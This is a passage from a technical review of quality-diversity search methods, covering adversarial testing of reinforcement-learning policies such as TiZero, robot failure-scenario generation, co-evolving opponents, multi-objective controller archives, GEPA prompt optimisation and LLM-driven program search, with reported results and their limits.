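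Samvelyan, Paglieri and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Agent Diagnostics for Robustness via Illuminated Diversity*, avoid this problem by looking for positions where another policy does better. Their method, MADRID, tested TiZero, a policy that had learned to play eleven-a-side matches in the simulator Google Research Football over 45 days of training. They score each position by its *regret*, the difference between the best possible result and TiZero's own. Nobody has a perfect football policy, so they use a reference policy instead:

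$$\text{regret}=V(\text{reference},\text{TiZero})-V(\text{TiZero},\text{TiZero})$$

$V$ is 1 if the team named first scores, −1 if it concedes, and 0 if there is no goal. Play stops at the first goal or after 128 steps, compared with 3,000 in a full match. A positive regret means the reference policy achieved a higher $V$ than TiZero did from the same position against the same opponent.

The 51 reference policies are 48 versions of TiZero saved during its training and the three bots that come with the simulator. The archive divides the pitch into 160 squares and has one cell for each pairing of a reference policy with the square the ball is in, or 8,160 cells in all. A candidate consists of the coordinates of the ball and the 20 outfield players, and mutation changes these by small random amounts.

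From random positions, the average regret was slightly below zero because TiZero is stronger than the reference policies. But in about 90% of the positions in MADRID's archive, a reference policy did better than TiZero. The reference policies scored in about 70% of these short episodes, and most of the others ended without a goal. A version that kept an archive but drew every new position from scratch did nearly as well at first and then fell behind, so it helps to build new positions from ones where TiZero has already done poorly.

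Lucky scores probably make these figures somewhat too high, since the program tested each position only four times. The recordings of individual episodes are better evidence. Samvelyan and colleagues watched the positions with the highest regret and described 11 kinds of failure. TiZero's players passed to teammates who were clearly offside, and sometimes shot into their own goal for no apparent reason. They always sprinted, so they missed easy shots and could not stop an opponent who walked past with the ball. Even the weakest bot passed to a better-placed teammate in situations where TiZero kept the ball and had its shot blocked.

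The grid did not distinguish these kinds of failure, since its cells record only where the ball starts and which reference policy plays. It spread the search over the pitch, and people then watched the failures and sorted them. A descriptor of the situation is easy to compute, but two cells where the ball starts far apart may expose the same flaw in the policy.

### More faults and more kinds of fault

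In *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning*, Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues (2024) describe the policy's behaviour instead. They tested trained policies on three standard problems.

| | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task | Land a spacecraft | Walk over rough ground | Collect a passenger and deliver them |
| Candidate | The initial push on the craft | A list of 15 obstacles | Positions of taxi and passenger, and the destination |
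| Descriptor | Position and vertical speed at first touchdown | Average distance from the goal and average body angle | Number of actions before pick-up and from there to drop-off |

A test either passes or fails, so the result alone can't guide a search step by step. Mazouni and colleagues therefore scored each test by the policy's total reward and looked for situations that make it as low as possible. They compared MAP-Elites and novelty search with random testing and with MDPFuzz, a specialised tool that favours tests leading to unfamiliar sequences of states. Each method ran ten times, with 5,000 tests per run. The table shows how many more or fewer faults each method found than random testing.

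| | Lunar Lander | Bipedal Walker | Taxi |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAP-Elites | +206% | +30% | +12% |
| Novelty search | +152% | +56% | −23% |
| MDPFuzz | about the same | +17% | −27% |

MAP-Elites was the only method that beat random testing on all three problems. Mazouni and colleagues suspect that MDPFuzz had unsuitable settings for Lunar Lander, so its result there may understate what it can do.

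The evidence that the faults were also more varied is weaker. MAP-Elites and novelty search found faults in clearly more cells than random testing only on Lunar Lander, where the gains were 189% and 138%. These gains are slightly smaller than the gains in the number of faults, so the two methods covered more kinds of failure because they found more failures, and each fault added about as much variety as one found at random. On Bipedal Walker, finding 30% more faults did not clearly increase the number of cells with a fault.

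A second measure, the distance between the final states of failed runs, gave a different ranking. On Lunar Lander, the final states of failures found by MAP-Elites and novelty search were up to 30% closer together than those from random testing. Mazouni and colleagues explain that the descriptor records the first touchdown. The craft may touch down in many places, then slide and crash into the same edge of the landscape each time. A developer would probably count these crashes as one problem if the slide causes them, and as several if the landing does.

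To see how much the choice of descriptor matters, they repeated the Bipedal Walker test with four pairs of features. MAP-Elites found between 11.5% and 30% more faults than random testing, whichever pair it used. Novelty search found between about 20% fewer and 90% more, depending on the pair. It relies entirely on the descriptor to decide what to try next, whereas MAP-Elites also favours low rewards. A tester who isn't sure which features matter is therefore safer with MAP-Elites.

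All these tests fixed the simulator's random events, so each starting situation always produced the same run. This prevents lucky scores, but a situation that causes a crash with one sequence of random events may be harmless with another.

### Scenarios that could really happen

When a robot works with a person, the search can also produce scenes that make no sense. *Algorithmic Scenario Generation as Quality Diversity Optimization* (Nikolaidis, 2024) gives the example of a robot arm that helps with cooking. The user normally empties the boiling water from a pot, and the robot then puts the pot back on the stove. In one kitchen the stove is far from the sink, and one day the user forgets to empty the pot. The robot picks up the full pot, stretches towards the stove, reaches the limit of its strength and drops the pot.

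A candidate here is a set of object positions and settings for a simulated person. The score is high when the person and the robot work together badly. The descriptors could be how rationally the person behaves and how far the pot is from the stove. But if the search can place objects anywhere, it may put the pot out of the robot's reach, and we would learn nothing about the policy from the resulting failure.

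One way to prevent this is to make validity the objective. In earlier work on levels for a Mario game, Nikolaidis and his collaborators scored each level by how much of it a planning program could complete. But the search then can't optimise for anything else, such as how badly a team performs, and it still uses many evaluations on invalid levels. They later let the search propose any scene, then used an optimisation program to find the smallest change that would make the scene satisfy a list of rules. To keep scenes realistic as well as valid, they can also search among the outputs of a generative model trained on human-designed environments.

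A valid scene may still be impossible for any policy to solve. MADRID addresses this by using regret, which is high for a position only if some reference policy does better there than the policy being tested. In the Bipedal Walker tests, the obstacles were far enough apart for a perfect walker to pass them all. The repair rules ensure only that the scene itself is possible.

Another difficulty is that many failures get exactly the same score, for instance because the robot ran out of time. Nikolaidis's search learns which changes have recently improved the archive and makes more changes of that kind. With an ordinary archive, a first failure scoring 100 in an empty cell is an improvement of 100, but a second one in the same cell is an improvement of 0. Once the search has filled the cells around it with equal scores, it has nothing to tell it where to go next. His remedy is to compare a candidate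 scoring $f$ with a threshold $t$ for the cell, which rises only gradually:

$$t \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,t+\alpha f$$

With $\alpha=0.1$, the value used for robots, repeated failures scoring 100 in the same cell count as improvements of 100, 90, 81 and so on, so the search can spend longer refining a promising kind of failure. It also moves towards cells it has rarely visited, because their thresholds are still low.

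Simulating a person and a robot is slow, so a neural network first predicts the outcome of each scene. The search uses these predictions to fill a provisional archive. The program then repairs and simulates a sample of the scenes, stores the real results in the final archive and retrains the network on them. Wrong predictions therefore waste some simulations but do not enter the final archive.

In one test, a person and a robot shared a workspace with three packages, and the robot had to predict which package the person would go to next. In one failure, the person moved too fast for the robot to predict in time, and both went to the same package. In another, the robot predicted correctly, but the arrangement of the packages forced its arm towards its joint limits and it had to plan again. The search covered both kinds of failure because one of its descriptors was how confident the robot was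 in a wrong prediction.

In a second test, a simulated person steered the robot with a joystick. When the objects were far enough apart, the search found no timeouts, however erratic the steering was. When they were closer together, it found arrangements that caused a timeout even when the steering was almost perfect. Uniform sampling filled much less of the archive, partly because randomly placed objects nearly always have a similar average distance from each other. Nikolaidis reports that his group used such failures to redesign the robot's cost function, the formula it uses to choose its movements. He says that building more realistic models of human behaviour is an open problem, since a failure matters only if a real person could behave like the simulated one.

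### Failures and failure rates

An archive can prove that a policy fails in certain situations, but it doesn't measure how often the policy fails in use. In MADRID, TiZero did slightly better than the reference policies from random positions but worse in about 90% of archived ones, because the search kept the positions where TiZero did worst. Even the result for random positions is weak evidence about real matches, where players don't start from random places on the pitch.

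To measure a failure rate, a developer has to sample situations as they occur in use. If 3,000 independently sampled situations produce no failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%. A sample of that size can easily miss a failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses, while a search may find it quickly. One realistic example of a robot mishandling a pot of boiling water may be enough reason to change the policy, whatever the rate, but the developer would want to know the rate before changing a policy over a missed pass in a football game.

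The archive can help the developer decide where to measure. If all timeouts in the joystick test occur when objects are close together, the developer can check how often people place objects that way. Cells without failures are weaker evidence because, as with empty cells in an archive of prompts, the search may not have been thorough enough.

### When the opponent changes too

The searches described so far keep the policy under test fixed. This suits a tester examining one finished system, but a search against a fixed opponent can become too specialised. Samvelyan and colleagues cite attacks on KataGo, a very strong Go program. The attacking policies won more than 97% of their games against it by triggering its blunders, but they had learned very little about Go, and human amateurs beat them easily. A defender trained only against these attackers could end up equally specialised.

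A policy's failures can also depend on the combination of opponent and situation. Samvelyan describes MAESTRO, a training method that looks for the pair of opponent and environment with the highest regret. Suppose opponent X causes a regret of 0.6 on each of two maps, while opponent Y causes 0.9 on map 1 and 0.1 on map 2. A tester who chose the opponent and the map separately, each by its average regret, would pick X and map 1, where the regret is only 0.6, and would miss the worst case, Y on map 1.

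If both sides improve, however, stored scores go out of date. A cat that caught every mouse last week may catch none of this week's. The archive guarantees described earlier then no longer apply, because they assume that scores never change. Descriptors also go out of date, because the path a cat takes depends on the mouse it is chasing.

A method called GAME handles this by evolving one side at a time. It freezes 50 mice and searches for cats that catch them, keeping a separate archive of up to 20 cats for each mouse. It then freezes 50 of those cats and searches for mice that escape them. Scores stay valid within a turn because the opponents do not change, and each turn begins with new archives. After each turn, GAME still has to choose which 50 of up to 1,000 candidates become the next opponents.

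The original version grouped candidates by how their games looked and took the best from each group. In *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity* (January 2026), Anne, Turati and colleagues object that these candidates had faced different opponents, so a mediocre cat could look good because its mouse was easy to beat. They propose holding a tournament first, in which every candidate plays all 50 previous opponents. They tested two ways of using the results. This invented example shows both with four cats and three mice, where higher scores are better for the cat.

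| Cat | Mouse 1 | Mouse 2 | Mouse 3 | Mice from easiest to hardest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 1, 2, 3 |
| B | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 1, 2, 3 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 3, 2, 1 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 1, 3, 2 |

The *Pareto* rule treats the score against each mouse as an objective and selects with NSGA-III. With room for three cats, it keeps A and C, which are undominated, and then B, which only A dominates. The *Ranking* rule uses the last column. It groups cats that find the same mice easy and keeps the cat with the best average in each group, which gives A, C and D. D is weak, but it is the only cat that finds mouse 2 the hardest to catch, so it poses a different challenge to the next generation of mice.

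Anne and colleagues compared these rules with the original rule and with random choice in Pong, in a cat-and-mouse game, and in a game with two pursuers and two evaders. Small neural networks controlled the players. They ran each method 20 times, with 1.5 million games per run, including the games in its tournaments. At the end, the selected players from all methods competed in one large tournament. The table gives the median results for the cats.

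| Rule for choosing opponents | Win rate of the best cat | Best answer to the hardest mouse |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking | 56.7% | 0.81 |
| Pareto | 52.6% | 0.60 |
| Original, by behaviour | 42.0% | 0.47 |
| Random | 39.5% | 0.48 |

For the last column, the researchers took the highest score that any cat in the set achieved against each mouse, and then the lowest of these scores. A score above 0.5 means that the cat caught the mouse. In a typical run with the Ranking rule, every mouse was caught by at least one cat in the set. With the original rule, at least one mouse escaped every cat. The original rule did no better than random choice, which suggests that how a candidate's games look against one opponent is a poor guide to how much it challenges others.

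Variety alone was less informative. Anne and colleagues also counted the kinds of challenge in each set, using groups based on the ranking of opponents. In the pursuer-evader game, random choice scored slightly higher on this count than the Ranking rule, but its pursuers did worse against the hardest evaders.

The method uses up to 50,000 games, a third of the budget, just to choose 50 opponents. The games were simple, and three well-chosen opponents were typically enough to beat every member of a set at least once, so there may have been few distinct strategies to find.

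### Programs that fight each other

The game Core War leaves more room for invention. Programs called warriors share a simulated computer memory, and a warrior wins by making the others crash while it keeps running. It can copy itself, overwrite memory at random or scan for enemy code. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write and modify warriors. In each round, MAP-Elites searches for a warrior that does well against the winners of all the earlier rounds, and the new winner becomes an opponent in later rounds.

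A warrior's score depends on which others survive. When two warriors fight, each earns points at half the full rate while both are alive, and a sole survivor earns at the full rate. A warrior therefore gains by outlasting its opponents. Because it faces a growing list of earlier winners, it can't rely on a trick that works against only one of them.

Kumar and colleagues report that later warriors became more robust in general, but that separate runs converged on similar behaviour. This is useful for someone who wants one strong warrior, but less useful for a tester who wants many kinds of attack. A warrior that has to beat many opponents at once needs a strategy that works against all of them, and few such strategies may exist. Anne and colleagues similarly argue that training against earlier versions of oneself searches for the most robust solution, not for every way of beating a given opponent.

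In *DEI* (May 2026), Donaghy and Rastogi asked whether several language models would find more variety than one. They ran four copies of the search in parallel, each with a different model as the mutator: GPT-5.4-mini, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. After each round, every search sent its winner to the others, which added it to their opponents and stored it if it belonged in an empty cell. For comparison, they ran four searches that all used the same model, and a single search. Each search in a group of four made 62 calls per round and the single search made 250, so the totals were nearly equal.

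| | Coverage | QD-score |
|---|---|---|
| One search | 63.0% | 20.46 |
| Four searches, same model | 59.0% | 29.85 |
| Four searches, different models | 80.6% | 45.90 |

The figures for the groups of four come from a merged archive that keeps the best warrior in each cell. Splitting the budget among four copies of one model did not raise coverage, while using four different models raised it by more than 17 percentage points. When searches using different models exchanged winners, 42% to 48% of the winners a search received belonged in cells it had not filled, compared with 9% to 35% when all four used the same model. A language model seems to return to the same kinds of program even when more copies of it are run.

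The QD-scores are less reliable. According to a chart caption in the same paper, the four searches with the same model had the highest QD-score, which contradicts the table. A warrior's score also depends on its opponents, and each search built up its own list of opponents, so a higher total may partly reflect weaker ones.

To compare quality more fairly, Donaghy and Rastogi tested every winner against the same set of human-written warriors and measured the share it beat or tied. The mixed group had the highest average for all four models.

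| Mutator | One search | Four searches, same model | Four searches, different models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.775 | 0.825 | 0.850 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.750 | 0.725 | 0.767 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.650 | 0.700 | 0.767 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.650 | 0.538 | 0.700 |

Most of these differences are small compared with the variation between runs, and there were few runs. It is encouraging that the differences consistently go in the same direction, but the gain in coverage is much clearer than the gain in strength. Weaker models may also benefit simply from receiving the winners of stronger ones. Mixing models is worth trying for a tester who has access to several, because it requires no extra calls, but Donaghy and Rastogi tested it only in Core War.

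## Searching for policies: controllers, prompts and programs

Researchers may search for a set of policies to choose from later, or for one policy that is as good as possible. Robotics researchers often want a set, because a robot may need different controllers at different times. Searches for prompts and programs usually return one winner, and keep a varied pool along the way only because it may lead to a better one. Maintaining variety may be worthwhile for one aim but not for the other.

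### Controllers for changed conditions

Suppose a robot breaks a leg and only one in five kinds of gait still works. If its ten stored gaits are near copies, they work or fail together, and the robot has a 20% chance of being able to walk. If they are ten different kinds that fail independently, the chance that at least one works is $1-0.8^{10}$, or about 89%. The robot still has to find one that works, and if it has time to try only three, its chance is 49%. Real gaits don't fail independently, since one broken joint can rule out every gait that uses it, so the 89% and 49% figures are too high.

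*Improving the Data Efficiency of Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity through Gradient Assistance* (Janmohamed, Pierrot and Cully, 2023) cites a 2015 study by Cully and colleagues as evidence that a repertoire of controllers lets a damaged robot adapt. *Preference-Conditioned Gradient Variations for Multi-Objective Quality-Diversity* (Janmohamed, Faldor and colleagues, 2024) cites the same study on adapting to a different change, the move from a simulator to a real robot. A robot may fall over on a real floor when it uses the controller that scored best in simulation, but keep walking with one that scored slightly lower.

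The designer has to choose descriptors before knowing what will change. For a two-legged robot, the pattern of foot contacts separates walking from hopping, but on a slippery floor the important difference may be how far the robot leans. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *AutoQD*, therefore compute descriptors from everything a policy does. They start from its *occupancy measure*, which gives the share of time the policy spends in each state $s$ taking each action $a$, with early steps counting more:

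$$\rho(s,a)=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(S_t=s,\,A_t=a)$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. If the policy can observe the full state, then under standard assumptions the occupancy measure uniquely determines the policy.

A policy's occupancy measure, which describes how often it visits each state and action, is far too large to use directly. The program therefore passes each recorded state and action through a fixed set of random cosine functions and averages the results to get a list of numbers for each policy. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis prove that the distance between two such lists approximates a standard distance between the policies' occupancy measures, and that the error shrinks with more recordings and more functions. The program then compresses the lists into a few descriptors that capture most of the variation among the stored policies. It alternates between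 searching with the current descriptors and recalculating them from the larger archive. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis report that this method finds varied, high-performing policies on simulated control tasks without hand-written descriptors.

The compression gives more weight to policies with high rewards, so that the search explores differences among good policies. But those rewards are measured on the undamaged robot. The compression may give little weight to differences among three-legged limps because they are all slow, even though the robot will need to limp if it loses a leg.

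### A Pareto front in every cell

A robot may also have several objectives. In this invented example, higher speed and lower energy use are better.

| Gait | Speed | Energy |
|---|---|---|
| Fast hop | 3 | 8 |
| Slow hop | 2 | 5 |
| Fast shuffle | 2 | 6 |
| Slow shuffle | 1 | 2 |

The slow hop dominates the fast shuffle, so an archive that keeps only undominated candidates deletes the fast shuffle. MAP-Elites keeps one hop and one shuffle, so it loses either the fast or the economical version of each. *Multi-Objective MAP-Elites* (MOME) keeps all four gaits because it stores a separate Pareto front in each cell. If damage later stops the robot from hopping, the fast shuffle is the only gait left that reaches a speed of 2.

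MOME picks a non-empty cell at random, picks a random member of that cell's front, and alters it. It adds the new candidate to the cell that matches the candidate's behaviour, unless a member there dominates it, and removes any members that the candidate dominates. Each front has a maximum size, and when a front is full, the new candidate replaces a random member.

Both random choices cause problems. If a front contains nine nearly identical slow gaits and one fast gait, the program picks the fast one as a parent only a tenth of the time, so the crowded part of the front becomes more crowded. Random replacement can also delete the fast gait. Janmohamed, Pierrot and Cully's method, MOME-PGX, uses crowding distance for both choices, favouring isolated parents and deleting the most crowded member of a full front.

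MOME-PGX also replaces half of the random mutations with directed ones. For each objective, it trains a *critic*, a neural network that predicts how much future reward an action will bring. It then uses the critic to work out how to change a controller's weights to raise that reward. With two objectives and 256 new candidates per round, 128 come from random variation, 64 from changes towards higher speed and 64 from changes towards lower energy use.

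Janmohamed and colleagues tested this on four simulated robots with controllers of 5,000 to 6,500 weights. The descriptor was the share of time each foot touched the ground. MOME and MOME-PGX kept up to 50 controllers in each of 128 cells, and NSGA-II and SPEA2 had populations of 6,400, the same maximum total. They ran each method 15 times on each robot, with 1,024,000 evaluations per run.

An archive's score was the sum of the hypervolumes of the fronts in all its cells. MOME-PGX had the highest score on all four robots, and about twice the score of MOME, NSGA-II and SPEA2 on the two hardest. It needed between 4.3 and 42 times fewer evaluations than MOME to reach the same score, not counting the computation used to train the critics.

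The total puts NSGA-II and SPEA2 at a disadvantage because they aren't designed to fill a grid. But MOME-PGX also won when the researchers ignored the cells and measured the hypervolume of each method's best trade-offs overall. Most of that lead probably comes from the critics. An older method that has a critic but adds the two objectives together also beat MOME, NSGA-II and SPEA2 on overall hypervolume, and those three often found no fast controllers. The comparison therefore tests how to mutate large neural networks more than it tests which candidates to keep.

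Tests of the separate parts show that selection also matters. MOME with only the crowding rules did better than MOME with only the critics on one robot and worse on two others. The full method beat every partial version on three of the four robots. On three robots, a critic for speed alone was about as useful as critics for both objectives, because random mutation easily finds controllers that use little energy.

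Training one critic per objective takes more computation as objectives are added, and each directed change targets only one objective. The later method by Janmohamed and colleagues trains a single critic that takes the desired weights as an input, so it can direct changes to a controller using weights of, say, 70% for speed and 30% for economy. The method matched or beat MOME-PGX on six tasks, two of which had three objectives.

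### How GEPA chooses a prompt to rewrite

A language model can read a record of what went wrong and suggest a correction to a prompt, which has no weights for a critic to adjust. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) introduces a prompt optimiser based on this idea. It can improve systems with several prompts, such as one for writing a search query and another for writing the answer.

In each round, GEPA picks a candidate from its pool and runs it on a few training tasks. A language model reads the transcripts, the scores and any written feedback, such as an error message, and rewrites one of the candidate's prompts. If the new version does better on the same few tasks, GEPA tests it on a full validation set and adds it to the pool.

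GEPA treats every validation task as a separate objective when it picks a candidate. Suppose the pool contains three prompts, tested on four tasks:

| Prompt | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average | Tasks led |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.55 | 2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 1 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.60 | 1 |

A greedy search always rewrites C, which has the best average. GEPA lists every prompt that has the best score on some task, removes any that another listed prompt dominates, and picks from the rest in proportion to the number of tasks each one leads. Here it picks A half the time, and B and C a quarter of the time each. The removal step matters when prompts tie. A prompt with scores of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6 would share the lead on task 4, but GEPA would drop it because C dominates it.

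This rule is narrower than Pareto selection. Suppose a fourth prompt scores 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5. No other prompt dominates it and its average of 0.725 is the highest, but it doesn't have the top score on any task, so GEPA would never rewrite it. GEPA would still return this prompt if the search ended there, because it makes the final choice by average score.

The rule behaves differently when each answer is simply right or wrong. A prompt then leads every question it answers correctly and every question that no prompt answers correctly. Suppose one prompt gets 60 of 100 questions right, another gets 50, and both miss the same ten. They lead 70 and 60 questions, so GEPA picks the better one only 54% of the time. This is much weaker selection pressure than in a binary tournament, so the population stays varied for longer.

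Agrawal and colleagues tested the rule on Qwen3 8B by replacing it and leaving the rest of GEPA unchanged. One alternative always rewrote the prompt with the best average score, and another kept the four best prompts.

| | HotpotQA | IFBench | HoVer | PUPA | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 42.3 | 36.9 | 35.3 | 80.8 | |
| Rewrite the best | 58.3 | 30.4 | 45.3 | 85.5 | 6.1 |
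| Keep the best four | 57.3 | 36.4 | 41.0 | 81.1 | 5.1 |
| GEPA's rule | 62.3 | 38.6 | 52.3 | 91.9 | 12.4 |

GEPA's rule roughly doubled the gain and gave the best results on all four tasks. Keeping the four prompts with the highest average scores was no better than keeping one, probably because those four are often closely related. A larger pool therefore helps only if the rule for filling it uses something other than the average score.

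GEPA can also combine two candidates by taking each prompt in the system from whichever candidate improved it more. Over six tasks, this raised the average score on GPT-4.1 Mini from 65.2 to 66.4, but lowered it on Qwen3 8B from 54.9 to 52.4. Agrawal and colleagues suspect that combining candidates works only after separate lines of prompts have had time to develop different improvements.

At the end, GEPA returns one prompt, which in the first example is C, with an average of 0.60. Using the best prompt for each task would raise the average to 0.825. *optimize_anything* (Agrawal, Lee and colleagues, 2026), which extends GEPA from prompts to any text, including code, offers this as an option. All tasks share one pool during the search, which then returns the best candidate for each task.

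Sharing the pool helped on code for graphics processors, where a technique that speeds up one operation often works for others. It hurt results on circle packing, where the aim is to fit circles with the largest total radius into a square. A search for 26 circles alone scored 2.636, but the score fell to 2.597 when the search covered 11 different numbers of circles together, because a good arrangement for one number doesn't help with another.

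GEPA's gains depend heavily on the model. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, October 2026) tested it on two newer models that reason before they answer, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Qwen3.8-27B. On mathematics questions, accuracy rose from 85.2% to 90.8% for DeepSeek and from 82.8% to 90.4% for Qwen3.8. On HotpotQA, where Qwen3 8B had gained 20 points, neither model improved, and for Qwen3.8 GEPA returned the prompt it had started with. The newer models already gave short, well-sourced answers with a one-line instruction, so a better prompt could add little.

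The DeepSeek runs evaluated only nine prompts on the full validation set for HotpotQA and three for mathematics. A selection rule can make little difference when there are only three prompts to choose from, so the mathematics gain probably came mostly from rewriting the prompts. GEPA's selection rule can matter only in searches long enough to build up a pool of prompts.

### Helpfulness and safety in one search

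Several of the studies described earlier evolve a system to be both useful and safe. EvoPref evolves adapters, Sinha and colleagues evolve prompts, and Yu and colleagues evolve the harness around a coding agent.

GEPA's tests include a related task, PUPA, in which a system must delegate work to another model while preserving the user's privacy. GEPA raised the score from 80.8 to 91.9. Each answer gets a single score, so the rise alone doesn't show whether privacy improved, answer quality improved, or both.

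The extended version of GEPA can use separate metrics as its objectives, so a company could give it helpfulness and refusal. In the company's table from the start of this reference, prompt A has the highest helpfulness and prompt C the highest refusal, so GEPA's rule would rewrite each of them half the time. It would never rewrite B, the compromise with 0.80 on both, because B leads neither metric. With so few objectives, the rule keeps only the specialists, much as Schaffer's 1985 algorithm tended to do.

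The result is quite different if the company instead makes every test question an objective. Suppose the questions are 100 ordinary and 100 harmful requests, a prompt handles each one either correctly or incorrectly, and for every request, at least one prompt handles it correctly.

| Prompt | Correct on ordinary requests | Correct on harmful requests | Requests led | Chance of being picked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
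| A | 90 | 60 | 150 | 24.6% |
| B | 80 | 80 | 160 | 26.2% |
| C | 60 | 95 | 155 | 25.4% |
| D | 70 | 75 | 145 | 23.8% |

B is now the most likely parent, and even D survives. B has better totals than D, but it dominates D on individual requests only if it correctly handles every request that D does. D asks users what they intend, so it probably gets some requests right that B gets wrong. Scoring each request separately can therefore protect an unusual approach without any descriptor, but only if the approach changes which requests the assistant gets right. Two prompts that differ only in politeness would still compete as if they were the same.

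The mix of requests in the test set also implicitly weights the two success rates. With equal numbers of ordinary and harmful requests, the search would return B, which handles 80% correctly overall. With 300 ordinary requests and 100 harmful ones, and the same success rates, A would get 330 right and B 320, so the search would return A, even though it refuses only 60% of harmful requests. A company that wants to control this trade-off should look at the whole pool before it accepts the returned prompt.

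### Islands and grids of programs

A policy can also be a program, such as a rule for deciding which computer in a data centre runs which job. Google's AlphaEvolve uses a language model to rewrite programs and keeps those that score well. According to Agrawal and colleagues, it combines a MAP-Elites grid with islands, and has improved a 56-year-old bound on matrix multiplication and designed scheduling rules for Google's data centres. OpenEvolve is an open-source reimplementation.

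An *island* is a population that evolves mostly on its own and occasionally exchanges candidates with other islands. A grid keeps a candidate from displacing candidates of another kind, while islands slow the spread of any candidate. Suppose three approaches are equally good and each population drifts until only one is left. If four islands never exchange candidates, the probability that they all end with the same approach is $(1/3)^3$, or about 4%, because the last three must each match the first.

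Exchanging programs between islands weakens this protection. If one island finds a clearly better program and sends a copy to the others, selection spreads it there just as it would within one population. Wang, Shojaee and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Diverse Scientific Hypothesis Search with Large Language Models* that this problem is worst when the populations have separate roles. For example, one population might explore under weak selection while another refines the best candidates under strong selection. Strong candidates that move to the exploring population can take it over and end the exploration, while weak ones that move the other way are discarded at once.

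Their method, EvoDiverse, swaps candidates instead of copying them. It proposes to exchange candidate $x_1$ from the refining population for $x_2$ from the exploring one, and carries out the swap with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; e^{-c\,(h(x_2)-h(x_1))}\right\}.$$

Here $h$ is a score for which lower is better, and $c$ grows with the difference in selection strength. If the explorer's candidate is better, the swap always happens. If it is worse by 0.5 and $c=2$, the swap happens 37% of the time. The program adjusts $c$ so that roughly 30% to 50% of proposed swaps succeed. When the explorers find a strong candidate, the swap moves it to the refining population without leaving a copy behind.

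Wang and colleagues report better and more varied results than standard evolutionary search with the same budget in designing molecules, equations and algorithms. For molecules, they also instructed the model to propose novel structures in one population and refine known ones in the other, so the swap rule may not account for all of the improvement.

Islands can also be alike from the start if the same language model writes the programs on all of them. Donaghy and Rastogi reduced this problem in Core War by giving each search a different model.

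### An archive that starts out varied

Many program searches start from one program and rely on mutation for variety. *LEVI* (Tanveer, 2026) instead has a language model write a series of starting programs, each with instructions to differ from the earlier ones. LEVI keeps all of them, even the poor ones, and uses them to set the scale of its descriptors, which include the number of loops and other features of the code's structure. Its archive holds the best program found in each of 50 Voronoi cells. A small model makes about 90% of the edits. Occasionally, LEVI gives a larger model good programs from well-separated cells and asks it to write a different kind of program.

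Tanveer tested this design on two problems with parts of it removed, running each version three times. One problem was transaction scheduling, which means ordering database operations so that they rarely conflict. The other was spot scheduling, which means deciding when to use cheap cloud computers that the provider can take back at any time.

| Version | Transaction scheduling | Spot scheduling |
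|---|---|---|
| Full LEVI | 68.3 | 50.2 |
| Weaker descriptors | 68.0 | 45.2 |
| No varied starting programs | 62.8 | 42.3 |

Removing the varied starting programs hurt the search most. On spot scheduling, the search without them hardly improved after its first 100 evaluations. But these programs also give the search several chances at a good start and calibrate the archive, so their variety may be only part of the reason.

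Weaker descriptors mattered only on spot scheduling, which had several viable families of programs. Tanveer found that nearly all good programs for transaction scheduling belonged to a single family, so the descriptors had little to keep apart. The search also did slightly better on transaction scheduling without the larger model. On a third problem, balancing work between graphics processors, the search stalled at 57.2 without the larger model, while full LEVI reached 63.9.

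### Thirty search designs compared

In July 2026, Gupta, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Discovery Has No Universally Superior Harness*, tested 30 search designs on three mathematical problems with four language models, which gives 12 combinations. They used more than 3.1 million model outputs. The simplest design always rewrites the best program so far, and they built up to OpenEvolve from there by adding one part at a time:

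- choosing parents from the several best programs instead of only the best
- sometimes choosing a parent from all programs tried so far
- making fewer rewrites per round, over more rounds
- showing the model further programs as inspiration, with MAP-Elites to keep these varied
- running several islands

Gupta and colleagues ran each design five times on each combination, giving every design the same number of model outputs per run. They then estimated how often the best of a design's five runs would beat the best of the simplest design's five runs on at least 7 of the 12 combinations.

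The top design rewrote the best program 80% of the time and drew a parent from everything tried so far the other 20%. It won the comparison 91% of the time, while full OpenEvolve won 3% of the time. Choosing from several top programs, with no other change, did not produce a significant gain on any combination. Similarly, in the GEPA test, keeping the four best prompts was no better than keeping one.

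Even the 91% isn't firm evidence of a better design. On its own, it has a p-value of 0.023, meaning that a result at least this strong would occur by chance about 2% of the time if the two designs were equally good. But with 30 designs, one is quite likely to look that good by luck. Correcting for the number of designs raises the p-value to 0.68. Gupta and colleagues therefore conclude that no design reliably beat the simplest one. With only five runs per combination, the study could easily have missed a modest advantage.

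### What could reconcile the results

LEVI's results seem to show that variety helps, while the larger study seems to show that the mechanisms for maintaining it do harm. But both suggest that other designs can outperform OpenEvolve. With the same model and 750 evaluations, Tanveer's OpenEvolve runs scored 59.9 on transaction scheduling, against 67.6 for LEVI. Gupta and colleagues cite his work as further evidence that a different design can beat the standard one.

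One likely explanation is that each search in the designs Gupta and colleagues tested began with one program, so the grid and the islands had little variety to protect at first. LEVI creates variety before trying to preserve it, and the creation step had the largest effect in Tanveer's tests.

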